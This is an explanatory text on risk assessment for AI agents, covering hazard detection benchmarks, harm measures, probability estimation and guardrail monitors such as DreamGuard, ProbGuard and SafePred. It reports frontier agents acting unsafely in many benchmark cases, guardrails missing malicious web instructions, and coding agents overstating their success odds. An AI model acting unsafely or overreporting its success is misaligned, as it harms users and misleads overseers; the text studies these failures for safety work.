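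An agent with a complete plan should therefore look for hazards in the plan as a whole. Option B, for example, starts with a harmless archive but ends with a deletion. An agent that chooses one step at a time should ask which options each step would rule out.

### When the safest option is missing

Even if an agent assesses risks perfectly, it can compare only the options on its list. If the storage agent had thought only of option A, it might discover the danger but would have nothing safer to choose.

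In SafePred, the agent proposes several actions, and the system removes those whose predicted risk is above a limit. The agent chooses from the rest. If none remain, the agent receives an explanation of the predicted harms, revises its plan and proposes new actions, up to a fixed number of attempts.

An agent can also search more methodically by changing one feature of a risky option at a time. Shang and colleagues created their tests by changing six features of a scenario: how harmful the action's direct result is, how many people or things it affects, how vulnerable they are, how much else depends on them, whether anyone can stop the action first, and whether anyone can undo it. A designer could use the same features to look for safer options. For example, making the deletion in option A easier to undo leads to something like option B, and giving the owner a chance to stop it leads to option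 D.

Each new option takes time to assess. A longer list also makes it more likely that at least one option looks safe only because of a prediction error. The agent should therefore check its preferred option again, if possible with a different method. No search is guaranteed to find every option or outcome.

### How often agents notice a hazard

AURA-Eval, published in September 2026, tests whether language-model agents notice hazards during ordinary tasks. Shang and colleagues took 157 records of agents at work, none involving a deliberate attack, and cut each one at the moment a risk first appeared. For 54 of them, they also made a version that ended just before the agent carried out its decision, giving 211 unfinished records, known as trajectory prefixes.

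One record involves a request to switch off smart-home devices. The earlier cut tests whether a model realises that some devices should stay on. The later cut comes after the agent has retrieved a list of devices, and tests whether it leaves the refrigerator and security camera running.

The researchers edited these records to create more scenarios, for a total of 1,249 test cases. Each of 20 models read the unfinished records and wrote the agent's next thought and action. A panel of three language models judged whether the thought recognised the risk and whether the action was safe.

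Shang and colleagues also checked whether each case had a "safe path", a way to do what the user asked without causing the harm. A request to email the private key to a cryptocurrency account has no safe path, because sending the key exposes it, whereas a request to email only the account's public address has one. Without a safe path, an agent can still ask a question, suggest an alternative or refuse. Including both kinds of case prevents a model from looking good by refusing everything.

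The results for some of the models were as follows:

| Model | Recognised the risk, no safe path | Acted unsafely, no safe path | Acted unsafely, safe path available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 27% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77% | 32% | 5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 73% | 32% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75% | 33% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 40% | 7% |
| RealSafe-R1 32B | 70% | 36% | 13% |
| Qwen3 32B | 39% | 69% | 12% |
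| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 71% | 12% |
| Llama-3-8B | 24% | 83% | 22% |

Shang and colleagues class only the first five models as frontier models, although developers have since released stronger ones. When there was no safe path, these five failed to recognise the risk in 21% to 38% of cases. The published rates imply that they acted unsafely about 66% to 80% of the time when they missed the risk, compared with 13% to 22% when they recognised it. Noticing a hazard seems to help a great deal, but the comparison may exaggerate the benefit, since obvious hazards may also be easier to handle.

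All 20 models acted unsafely more often when there was no safe path. The five frontier models rarely refused when a safe path was available. When there wasn't one, they most often proposed an alternative, so they could sometimes add a safer option themselves.

Small changes to a scenario could undo this caution. Shang and colleagues changed scenarios so that nobody could review the action first. Across nine models, this led to unsafe actions in 45 of the 86 cases where a model had acted safely in the original scenario. Increasing the number of people or things affected had a smaller effect, leading to unsafe actions in 14 of 78 such cases.

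The recognition rates are less certain than the safety rates, because a panel of five models agreed with people on 68% of the recognition labels and 79% of the safety labels. The tests also cover only an agent's next action, so they do not measure how often it would later notice and correct a mistake.

### Hazards in the storage example

The storage agent now adds a hazard to each of its options:

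| Option | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| A: Delete the volume | The volume holds live customer data |
| B: Archive now, delete in a week | The volume holds live customer data |
| C: Compress log files | A program that reads the logs stops working |
| D: Ask the owner and wait | The nightly job starts late |

Options A and B share a hazard because both end by deleting the same volume. The archive may make the loss easier to repair, but it does not change whether customers are using the data. A list of dangerous actions would probably miss the hazard in option C. The agent could find it by checking which programs read the logs, or by asking a language model that has this information. Option D, asking, destroys nothing, but the agent has to include the effect of the delay when comparing it with the other three options.

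## Judging how bad each harm would be

The storage agent has found a hazard for each option, but it still needs a measure of severity to tell how much worse losing customer data would be than breaking a log reader.

### What makes a harm severe

How bad a harm is depends on its size, how many people it affects and how long it lasts. Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025) lists duration alongside scale and the populations affected. The same harm can be much worse for a vulnerable person. A leaked home address is a nuisance to most people but a danger to someone hiding from a violent partner. Consent also matters. A user who asks an agent to erase a shared folder has accepted the loss, but the colleagues who use the folder have not.

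Reversibility, one of the features that Shang and colleagues varied in their test scenarios, is another component. It overlaps with duration because a loss that nobody can repair also lasts a long time, so an agent that scores the two separately may count the same thing twice.

An agent can often check reversibility before it acts. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for restoring something exactly:

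- A full record of the earlier state exists.
- Whoever has to restore it can already do so without another person's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The third requirement explains why a backup cannot reverse a leak. The sender may delete the message, but the recipient has already read it.

Restoring even a good backup can cause damage. Waghmare and Sufi tested ways of undoing an agent's edit to a file. When someone else had edited the file after the agent, restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased that person's work. Merging the versions kept both sets of changes if they were in separate paragraphs, but someone had to resolve any changes that overlapped.

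Waghmare and Sufi also warn that knowing an action can be reversed does not replace judging how severe its harm would be, because it can do serious harm before anyone reverses it. For example, restoring a hospital's records in the evening does not help a patient who needed them that morning.

### Harm and responsibility for it

A current written example of these components comes from Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It lists eight factors that affect how much weight Claude should give a potential harm. Claude is meant to combine them in one overall judgement, so they appear in a single list. An agent with a separate risk step could sort them like this:

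| Factor in the constitution | What it helps to judge |
|---|---|
| Severity, including reversibility | How bad the harm is |
| Breadth, or how many people it affects | How bad the harm is |
| Vulnerability of the people involved | How bad the harm is |
| Probability that the action leads to harm | Likelihood |
| Counterfactual impact, such as whether the information is freely available anyway | How much difference the action makes |
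| Whether Claude is the proximate (direct) cause | Responsibility |
| How responsible Claude is, for instance if someone deceived it | Responsibility |
| Whether the person consented | Mostly responsibility |

Consent is the hardest factor to classify because it sometimes determines whether there is a harm at all, and in other cases seems to affect only responsibility for the harm. Taking £100 from someone is a harm, while accepting it as a gift usually isn't. But a patient who agreed to a risky operation suffers the same injury as one who didn't.

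Askell and colleagues also treat direct harm as generally worse than harm that occurs through someone else's free choice, and they hold uninstructed actions to a higher standard than instructed ones. In their example, a financial adviser who puts a client's money into bad investments unprompted is more culpable than one who does so on the client's instructions.

It is safer for an agent to estimate how bad a harm would be before it considers who is responsible. A client could lose the same amount whether or not a user ordered the action. If the agent lowers its severity estimate because a user gave the order, it will underestimate the harm to other people. In the marketing example from the previous section, the user's approval may have shifted some responsibility away from the agent, but it didn't protect the customers whose details the agent shared.

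The constitution also says that Claude should never treat an unhelpful response as "an automatically safe choice". A refusal can leave someone without information they need or leave a legitimate job unfinished. It can also harm Anthropic's reputation and weaken the case that an AI system can be both safe and helpful. Anthropic sells access to Claude, so it has a commercial reason to discourage refusals, but any agent has to assess doing nothing along with its other options, as Winfield's robot does.

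### Worse than what?

An outcome is harmful if it is worse than some other outcome, called the baseline. The baseline could be the situation before the agent acted, what would have happened if it had done nothing, or the result of the best alternative. Deleting a storage volume that is in use is usually worse than all three, so it counts as harmful whichever baseline is chosen.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a self-driving car that finds a stationary car in its path. It could alert its driver, Bob, but it is designed to give him 10 seconds to respond, and the collision is 8 seconds away. It steers into the safety fence instead, and Bob is injured. His injuries would have been much worse if it had carried on, but Bob argues that with a warning he could have swerved around the obstacle unhurt.

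Beckers and colleagues give Bob a utility of 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the other car. The baselines then lead to different answers:

| Baseline | Bob's utility in the baseline | Did steering into the fence harm him? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the car acted | 1 | Yes, by 0.5 |
| The car does nothing | 0 | No, he gained 0.5 |
| Best alternative, if the car's only other option was to carry on | 0 | No, he gained 0.5 |
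| Best alternative, if a warning would have worked | 1 | Yes, by 0.5 |

The last two rows use the same baseline but different sets of options for the car. So if an agent measures harm against its best alternative and thinks of only a few options, its actions will seem less harmful than they would after a longer search.

The other baselines also have faults. If an agent compares an outcome with the situation beforehand, it counts changes that were coming anyway, such as a patient's illness getting worse overnight, as harm it caused. Comparing with inaction can excuse too much. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) points out that an agent trained with this baseline gets no penalty for side effects that inaction would also cause. The paper suggests "following the road" as a better baseline for a driving agent, but notes that such baselines are hard to define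 for tasks in general.

### A formula for counterfactual harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn the comparison into a calculation. They start from a common philosophical account, on which an action harms someone if that person would have been better off overall without it. They replace "without it" with a default action, such as doing nothing or following standard practice, which the person using the formula chooses.

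Suppose an agent takes action *a* in circumstances *x*, and the outcome is *y*. Write *d* for the default action and *y\** for an outcome that *d* might have produced. When there is a limited number of possible outcomes, the harm is:

harm(*a*, *x*, *y*) = sum over all *y\** of [P(*y\** would have followed *d*, given *a*, *x* and *y*) × max(0, U(*d*, *x*, *y\**) − U(*a*, *x*, *y*))]

U is the utility for the person concerned. Each term is how much better off that person would have been under the default, multiplied by the probability of that alternative. If the person would have been no better off, "max" sets the term to zero, so a gain in one case cannot cancel a harm in another. Before acting, the agent doesn't know *y*, so it averages the harm over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

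Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. For every 100 patients:

- Treatment 1 cures 60 and has no effect on the other 40. Of those 40, 20 recover anyway and 20 die.
- Treatment 2 cures 80 and kills 20.

Both treatments have an 80% recovery rate, so if survival has a utility of 1 and death 0, both have an expected utility of 0.8. But the 20 in every 100 patients who die after treatment 1 would have died without it, so its expected harm is 0. Treatment 2 kills 20 in every 100, and 10 of them would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1.

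Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1. To give an agent the same preference, they multiply the harm by a factor they call harm aversion and subtract the result from the utility. If harm aversion is 1, treatment 1 still scores 0.8 but treatment 2 drops to 0.7.

They also applied the method to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to clinical trial data. A dose somewhat lower than the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the improvement in symptoms by only 2%.

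The agent can't do this calculation from outcome statistics alone. Both treatments have a 20% death rate, and no record can show whether a particular patient who died would have lived untreated. The agent has to estimate that from a causal model. This may be easier for the storage agent, which can usually predict that a volume will still be there tomorrow if nobody deletes it.

### Objections and a rival definition

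Beckers and colleagues object that, under this formula, the default action can never be harmful. Suppose a doctor prescribes the standard medicine and the patient has a rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the original illness. If standard practice is the default, the formula compares the prescription with itself and finds no harm. Richens and colleagues discuss a similar case and choose "no treatment" as the default instead, which gives the expected answer. But they have no general method for choosing the default, so someone has to choose it case by case.

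*Quantifying Harm*, a companion paper by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), raises a second objection. If "no treatment" is the default, a doctor who treats nobody does no harm, so withholding treatment would be better than treatment 2, even though 30 more patients in every 100 would die.

This is a serious problem for an agent that only minimises harm, but less so for one that follows Richens and colleagues in also counting utility. Such an agent would score giving no treatment at 0.5 and giving treatment 2 at 0.8 minus 0.1 times its harm aversion, so it would withhold treatment 2 only if its harm aversion were above 3. Harm aversion that high is a realistic possibility, since Richens and colleagues use values of 10 and 100 in their drug example.

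A third problem arises when something else would have caused the same damage. Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before a rebel group would have killed everyone in it. The refugees would have died anyway, so by the simple formula the bombing did no harm. By the same formula, an agent would do no harm if it deleted a live volume an hour before a faulty script would have done so. Richens and colleagues extend the formula so that it can ignore the second threat. Beckers and colleagues reply that choosing what to ignore gives the person building the model too much freedom.

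Their own definition replaces the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

1. The person ends up below the default utility.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The amount of harm is how far the actual utility falls below the default or the utility of the better outcome, whichever is lower. If there are several better outcomes, the largest gap counts. For example, suppose the customary tip for a meal is $20 but the diner has only $5. Leaving $5 does not harm the waiter, because the diner could not have done better. Leaving $1 harms the waiter by $4, not $19, because the diner could have left only $4 more.

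Beckers and colleagues set the default at being cured for both treatments. They count all 20 deaths from treatment 2 as harm because the treatment caused them, even if the disease would have killed some of those patients later. Treatment 1 also causes harm when a patient dies whom treatment 2 would have cured. That happens to 80% of the 20 who die, or 16 in every 100 patients.

| Expected share of patients harmed | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
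|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues, compared with no treatment | 0% | 10% |
| Beckers and colleagues, compared with being cured | 16% | 20% |

Both methods favour treatment 1, but the second makes the difference look much smaller. It also removes the problem of the doctor who treats nobody. Half of untreated patients die, and if the treatments' effects are independent, 92% of those who die would have been cured by at least one of them, so withholding treatment would harm 46% of patients.

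Someone still has to choose the default utility, and the choice can reverse a decision. Beckers and colleagues compare a medicine that keeps a patient stable, with a utility of 0.5, with an operation that either cures the patient (1) or kills them (0). Suppose the operation has a 10% chance of killing the patient. If the default is full health (1), the medicine causes a harm of 0.5 and the operation an expected harm of 0.1. If the patient has got used to life on the medicine and the default is 0.5, the medicine causes no harm and the operation an expected harm of 0.05.

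Beckers and colleagues give no general rule for choosing the default and see this flexibility as an advantage. Richens and colleagues object that the definition is too hard to compute except in simple models. Beckers and colleagues agree that it is hard to compute in general, but expect most practical cases to involve few variables.

An agent can't determine the right baseline from the facts alone under either definition. A designer can at least fix one baseline in advance for the agent to use with every option. Otherwise, the agent could make a deletion look harmless by comparing it with a disaster, and make asking the owner look harmful by comparing it with a perfect result.

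### Ordered grades

Once the agent has a baseline, it needs a scale. The simplest kind is a set of ordered grades. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, grades the actions of language-model agents from L0 to L6:

- L0: no harmful effect
- L1: an attempted harm that a control blocked
- L2: a reversible effect on the user alone
- L3: an irreversible effect on the user alone
- L4: an effect on other people or shared systems
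- L5: new access or powers for someone
- L6: a chain of harmful actions that get worse

Three language models graded 188 runs on this scale and agreed closely, scoring 0.91 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. But all three graded every L6 chain as L4, because they graded each chain by its worst single action and missed the escalation.

The scale also ignores the size of the harm. Permanently deleting one of the user's files and deleting all of them both count as L3, while giving an outsider access to a trivial file counts as L5. Grades like these can still support a simple rule, such as asking the user before any action at L4 or above, because that rule uses only the order of the grades.

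A common way to assess a risk is to grade its severity and likelihood from 1 to 5, then multiply the grades or look up the pair in a table called a risk matrix. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains that multiplying such grades has no defined meaning, because they show which of two things is greater but not by how much. For example, a runner who finishes fourth in a race does not necessarily take twice as long as the one who finishes second.

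Suppose the grades stand for the following invented costs and probabilities:

| Harm | Severity | Likelihood | Grades multiplied | Cost × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disaster | 5 (cost 1,000) | 1 (1%) | 5 | 10 |
| Frequent nuisance | 1 (cost 1) | 5 (90%) | 5 | 0.9 |
| Moderate fault | 2 (cost 10) | 3 (30%) | 6 | 3 |

Multiplying the grades gives the disaster the same score as the nuisance and a lower score than the moderate fault, although the disaster's expected cost is 11 times the nuisance's and more than three times the fault's. The ranking also depends on how the designer numbers the grades. Krisper lists 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 as another numbering in use. With those numbers, the disaster and the nuisance both score 16 and the moderate fault scores 8, so the disaster moves above the fault although neither harm has changed.

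Grades can also underrate frequent small harms. Krisper retells an example of two fuel leaks rated under an American military standard. The first releases an ounce five times an hour, and the second releases 10 pounds once a week. Both would probably get the highest frequency rating, but the first leak's severity counts as negligible, so its overall risk is "medium" while the second's is "high". Yet the first leak releases 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

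Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a typical risk matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. When the more severe hazards are also the less frequent ones, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Agents probably often face this pattern, because most of their everyday mistakes are minor. Cox recommends using matrices with caution, while Krisper would replace them with measured quantities.

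### Money, utility and separate dimensions

An agent can meaningfully multiply and add harms if it measures them in money or utility. Money is convenient when a harm has a known price, such as the cost of recovering a disk. Utility can also reflect that losing £1,000 is worse for a poor person than for a rich one. With either measure, somebody must decide how bad a leaked medical record is compared with a late delivery, and adding up the harms does not settle who should bear them. A single figure can also look more certain than it is. Krisper recommends estimating a range or a probability distribution, so that "between 500 and 2,000" stays distinct from "exactly 1,000".

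The third possibility is to estimate each kind of harm separately. Anthropic considers physical, psychological, economic and societal effects, and effects on people's autonomy. Separate estimates avoid putting a monetary value on privacy or health too early, and they let a reviewer see what kind of harm is at stake. Sometimes the agent can choose without such a value, because one option is at least as good as another on every dimension and better on at least one. More often, one option costs money and another exposes private data, so the agent needs a way to weigh them against each other. It can keep the separate estimates and combine them only when it has to choose.

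### Costs in the storage example

The storage agent uses a single numerical scale, with the same units as its benefit scores. Its baseline is leaving the volume and the log files alone. The costs below apply only if the harm happens:

| Option | Harm | Cost if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| A: Delete the volume | Customers lose live data permanently | 1,000 |
| B: Archive now, delete in a week | Customers lose access until the agent restores the archive | 20 |
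| C: Compress log files | A program that reads the logs stops working | 10 |
| D: Ask the owner and wait | The nightly job starts late | No separate cost |

Option D already has a low benefit score of 3 because waiting serves the task poorly, so a separate penalty for the delay would count it twice.

Since A and B share a hazard, the difference in reversibility alone makes A's harm 50 times as bad. B still does some harm, because customers may notice the missing data and act on it before the agent restores the archive. The figure of 20 assumes that the archive is complete. If programs keep writing to the volume during the week, the archive will lack their new data, so the agent should update it just before the deletion.

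## Estimating how likely each harm is

On the storage agent's scale, deleting a live volume has a severity of 1,000, but the agent still has to estimate how likely the volume is to be live. It could use records of similar cases, a simulator, a predictor trained on past runs, or a language model's forecast. All four are less reliable for harms that almost never happen.

### Counting past cases

The simplest estimate is a frequency. The agent's records cover 500 earlier volumes that looked as old as this one, and 10 of them turned out to be live, so the estimated probability that this volume is live is 10 / 500 = 0.02.

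This figure is useful only if the 500 volumes are a fair comparison. The real chance is probably higher if most of them held test data and this one belongs to the billing system, and probably lower if somebody recorded only the doubtful cases. The figure is also imprecise because 10 is a small count. A standard 95% interval for the rate runs from about 1% to 3.6%.

Many harms take several steps, so the agent also needs a way to combine frequencies. ProbGuard (first released as Pro2Guard), the stove monitor by Wang, Wei and two colleagues, does this by counting moves between states. Each state is a set of answers to a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. In the stove example, ProbGuard counted 184 moves from the state where the agent was in the kitchen and the stove was off. The stove was on after 31 of those moves, a probability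 of about 17%.

A program can use such counts to calculate the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state. Dhodapkar and Pishori used the same kind of model for their records of language-model agents. At each step, an agent in a safe state had a 32% chance of moving to mild risk, and an agent at mild risk had a 13% chance of breaking a safety rule. The two-step route from safe to mild risk to violation therefore has a probability of 0.32 × 0.13, or about 4%. Adding the probabilities of all the routes, including longer ones, gives the total chance of a violation.

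This calculation assumes that the next state depends only on the present one, which makes the model a Markov chain. If the states leave out whether the agent has read a private file, the model will give the same risk for sending an email whether or not the agent read such a file ten steps earlier, and collecting more runs won't correct this.

Another problem is a move that nobody has seen yet, which would get a probability of zero. ProbGuard avoids this by adding 1 to the count of every move that is possible in principle:

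P(next state) = (times seen + 1) / (all moves from this state + number of possible next states)

If the stove example had four possible next states, one that had never occurred would get an estimated probability of 1/188, or about 0.5%. That estimate is safer than zero, but it comes from the formula and not from any evidence about that move.

Wang and Wei learned each model from 30 runs. For their driving models, they calculate that it would take 185 to 1,016 runs to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error of at most 10 percentage points. Even that margin would be too wide for the storage agent, which needs to distinguish 2% from 0%.

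### Running a simulator many times

Winfield's robot simulated only one future for each action. To estimate a probability, an agent can simulate the same action many times and vary whatever it doesn't know, such as how fast a person is walking. If the person falls into the hole in 12 of 200 simulations, the estimate is 6%.

Running more simulations makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct errors in the simulator. If real people walk faster than the simulated ones, the estimate will still be wrong after a million runs. The agent has good reason to trust the result only if somebody has compared the simulator's frequencies with real ones under similar conditions.

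### Harms too rare to count

Suppose the agent has deleted many old volumes and none was live. The probability of deleting a live one may still be above zero, even though it hasn't happened yet. Hanley and Lippman-Hand made this point in 1983, according to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026). Engineers who certify safety face the same problem when no component has failed yet.

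A record with no harm in it can still rule out high rates of harm. If the true rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For small *p*, the bound is close to 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) gives the general form, −log(α)/*n*, where α is 0.05 for a 95% bound.

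| Clean cases | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 150,000 | 0.002% |

To show that a harm happens less than 0.2% of the time, the agent therefore needs about 1,500 cases in which it doesn't occur. The agent has to rule out lower rates for more severe harms, so the worst harms require the most data, even though nobody can study them by letting them happen.

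The cases have to be independent, but an agent's actions usually aren't, because an agent that misunderstands a task may make related mistakes throughout. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a proposed system for deciding which tool calls need checking, therefore uses only one record from each run to set a threshold with a statistical guarantee. If 1,500 clean actions came from 75 runs of 20 steps each, the agent has 75 independent cases, which show only that fewer than about 4% of runs cause harm.

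Harm can become likely over many actions even when each action carries little risk. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm in 10,000 independent actions is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%.

Importance sampling reduces the number of simulated runs needed by making a rare event more common in the simulator and then correcting for the change. Suppose a disk fails in 1 of 10,000 real runs, and the designer raises this to 1 in 100 in the simulator. A thousand simulated runs will contain about 10 failures. Because failures are 100 times as common as in real runs, each one counts as 1/100 of a failure. The total is 0.1 failures in 1,000 runs, which matches the real rate of 1 in 10,000. The designer already knew that rate, but the method is useful for estimating what happens after a failure, such as how often it loses data.

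*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how likely a language model is to produce harmful text. It covers single questions to models that do not reason before answering, and leaves agents that take many steps to future work.

Another approach is to extrapolate from near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test question would produce a harmful answer, even if the model's actual answer was harmless. They found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of questions grows. They transformed each probability *p* to −log(−log *p*), fitted a straight line through the ten highest values, and extended it to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of questions.

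For dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of forecasts made from 900 questions were within a factor of ten of the true value for the worst of 90,000 questions. That may be accurate enough to decide whether a problem deserves attention, but it is less helpful for a close choice, because an estimate of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. The method also assumes that later questions resemble the test questions, so it could miss a new kind of request.

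### DreamGuard: a trained risk predictor

Counting needs a short list of states, and most tasks for language-model agents don't come with one. A trained predictor can learn its own summary of the task instead. DreamGuard, which Lin and colleagues released in August 2026, checks each action before the agent carries it out:

1. A language model turns the task, the latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers. Training DreamGuard leaves this model unchanged.
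2. A small neural network updates a running state, a fixed-size set of numbers that summarises the task so far. The state doesn't grow, so a late check takes no longer than an early one.
3. The network predicts what the state would be after the proposed action. It doesn't try to predict the full text of a file or web page.
4. Two further networks score the predicted state from 0 to 1. One score is for immediate hazard, meaning that this action would itself cause harm. The other is for accumulating risk, meaning that the run seems to be heading towards harm.
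5. DreamGuard averages the accumulating-risk scores in two ways. A running average retains weak evidence that persists over many steps, while an average of the last few steps responds to a sudden rise.
6. It combines the hazard score with the two averages and compares the results with fixed thresholds.

It combines them with a formula called a noisy-or. Leaving out the weights, this is:

fused score = 1 − (1 − hazard) × (1 − running average) × (1 − recent average)

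If the three values are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the fused score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.64. A single high value raises the fused score, and several moderate ones can too. DreamGuard blocks the action if the hazard score reaches its threshold. If only the fused score reaches its threshold, DreamGuard holds the action for a more cautious response. It lets all other actions pass.

Lin and colleagues trained the network in two stages. It first learned to predict what agents would observe next, and then learned from runs in which each hazardous step was labeled. For accumulating risk, the target was 1 at the hazardous step and one step before it, about 0.51 two steps before and 0.26 three steps before. The researchers chose these numbers to encourage early warnings and didn't derive them from measured frequencies, so a score of 0.51 doesn't mean a 51% chance of harm. An agent therefore can't multiply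 the score by the size of the harm to calculate expected harm.

### Setting the thresholds

Since the scores are not probabilities, Lin and colleagues set the thresholds by conformal calibration, which uses only the ranking of scores from past cases. They ran DreamGuard on safe runs and recorded the highest fused score in each. Suppose there are 99 safe runs and the designer will accept false alarms on 5% of safe runs. The designer sorts the 99 recorded scores from lowest to highest and uses the 95th as the threshold. If a new safe run resembles the old ones, its highest score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places below, between or above the 99 scores. Five of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%.

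Designers set the blocking threshold from the hazard scores in the same way, but with a stricter limit on false alarms. The method works however the scores are distributed, but only if new runs resemble the calibration runs. Because it limits only false alarms, a predictor could meet the 5% limit and still miss every dangerous run by giving them all low scores. *CORA* (2026), which describes a similar system for agents that operate phones, instead sets its threshold from a limit on harm. This requires examples of harmful actions as well as safe ones.

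### How well DreamGuard predicts hazards

Lin and colleagues trained and calibrated DreamGuard on SafetyDrift, Dhodapkar and Pishori's collection of runs in which risk builds up, and then used the same thresholds on three other benchmarks. Those benchmarks mostly contain immediate hazards, such as malicious instructions hidden in a web page.

| Benchmark | Dangerous runs with an alarm | Safe runs with a false alarm |
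|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard also intervened before the first hazardous step in 96.3% of the dangerous runs, by an average of 3.6 steps. The percentages match 26 out of 27 runs, so the test set was probably small, and one more miss would have lowered the figure to about 93%. On ASSE-Security, it intervened early in only 34.8% of dangerous runs. Early warning worked better on the kind of data DreamGuard had trained on, though an alarm at the hazardous step can still prevent the harm. The AgentDojo results show that a conformal threshold can produce more false alarms when the new runs differ from the calibration runs.

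One published example also raises doubts about how the early warnings work. As an agent updates a vulnerable software package, the fused score rises to 0.34 and then falls to 0.007 over the first seven steps. The eighth step is a web request that the benchmark labels hazardous. The score jumps to 0.92, and DreamGuard holds the action. The score was almost zero just before the hazard, although Lin and colleagues present the example as accumulating risk.

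The running state seems important. Removing it and scoring each step separately raised false alarms on ASSE-Security from 9.8% to 73.7%.

DreamGuard also takes only about 25 milliseconds per check on a data-centre graphics processor. In a live test with an agent running on GPT-5.1, it raised the safety rate on 48 dangerous cases from 18.75% without a guardrail to 72.92%, and lowered the utility rate on 52 harmless cases from 94.23% to 90.38%. The target for false alarms in this test was 60% of safe runs, so the results don't show how DreamGuard would perform with a strict limit.

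### Describing consequences in words

SafePred, the system by Chen and colleagues that warned about changing a computer's main Python version, instead uses a language model to describe consequences in words. A fixed formula then computes a severity score from the model's list of safety rules that those consequences would break. The score depends only on which rules are listed, so if the model lists a rule, the score is the same whether breaking it is a remote possibility or nearly certain.

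The agent can use the description to revise its plan, but producing it is slow. SafePred took 7 to 19 seconds per check in Lin and colleagues' comparison.

SafePred's accuracy is harder to judge. In Chen and colleagues' own test, which used runs containing malicious instructions, it labelled 90.6% of steps correctly and raised false alarms on 4.5% of safe ones. When Lin and colleagues, who developed a rival system, tested it on SafetyDrift, it raised alarms on 37% of dangerous runs and 44% of safe ones. The two tests used different tasks and counted alarms differently.

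The three systems give the agent different things to work with:

| | ProbGuard | DreamGuard | SafePred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Chance of reaching an unsafe state | Risk scores from 0 to 1 | Predicted consequences and broken rules |
| What people supply | Definitions of the states, and past runs | Past runs with hazardous steps labelled | Written safety rules |
| Time per check | Under 50 milliseconds in household tasks | About 25 milliseconds | About 7 to 19 seconds |
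| Can the agent multiply it by a cost? | Yes, if the model is accurate | Not without converting it to a probability | No |

### Calibration

An agent can ask a language model for a probability directly, but a model can produce a number such as "5%" whether or not it has any basis. To test such forecasts, researchers compare them with outcomes. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. (This is a property of forecasts, whereas conformal calibration is a way to choose a threshold.)

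A common measure is expected calibration error. Researchers group similar forecasts, find the gap between the average forecast and how often the predicted events happened in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

Besides being calibrated, forecasts need to discriminate, which means giving higher probabilities to the cases where the event happens. If the storage agent gave every old-looking volume a 2% chance of being live, its forecasts would be calibrated but wouldn't help it find the 10 live ones. Discrimination is usually measured as the chance that a randomly chosen case where the event happens gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case where it doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

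Designers can often correct poor calibration with past data. They collect raw forecasts and their outcomes, then fit a curve that converts each forecast into the rate at which such events actually happened. If events with a raw forecast of 80% happened only 30% of the time, the curve turns 80% into 30%. *NEXUS* (2026), which describes a system that scores agents' plans for risk, reports that this kind of correction reduced calibration error by a factor of about 6.5.

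A correction of this kind adds little information about individual cases. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, it reduced calibration error by 94.5% but the average squared gap between forecast and outcome by only 9.3%. The squared gap also depends on how well the forecasts distinguish between cases.

### How well language models know their chances

Most evidence on agents concerns forecasts of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 100 difficult software tasks. A second agent running on the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

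| Model | Average forecast of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

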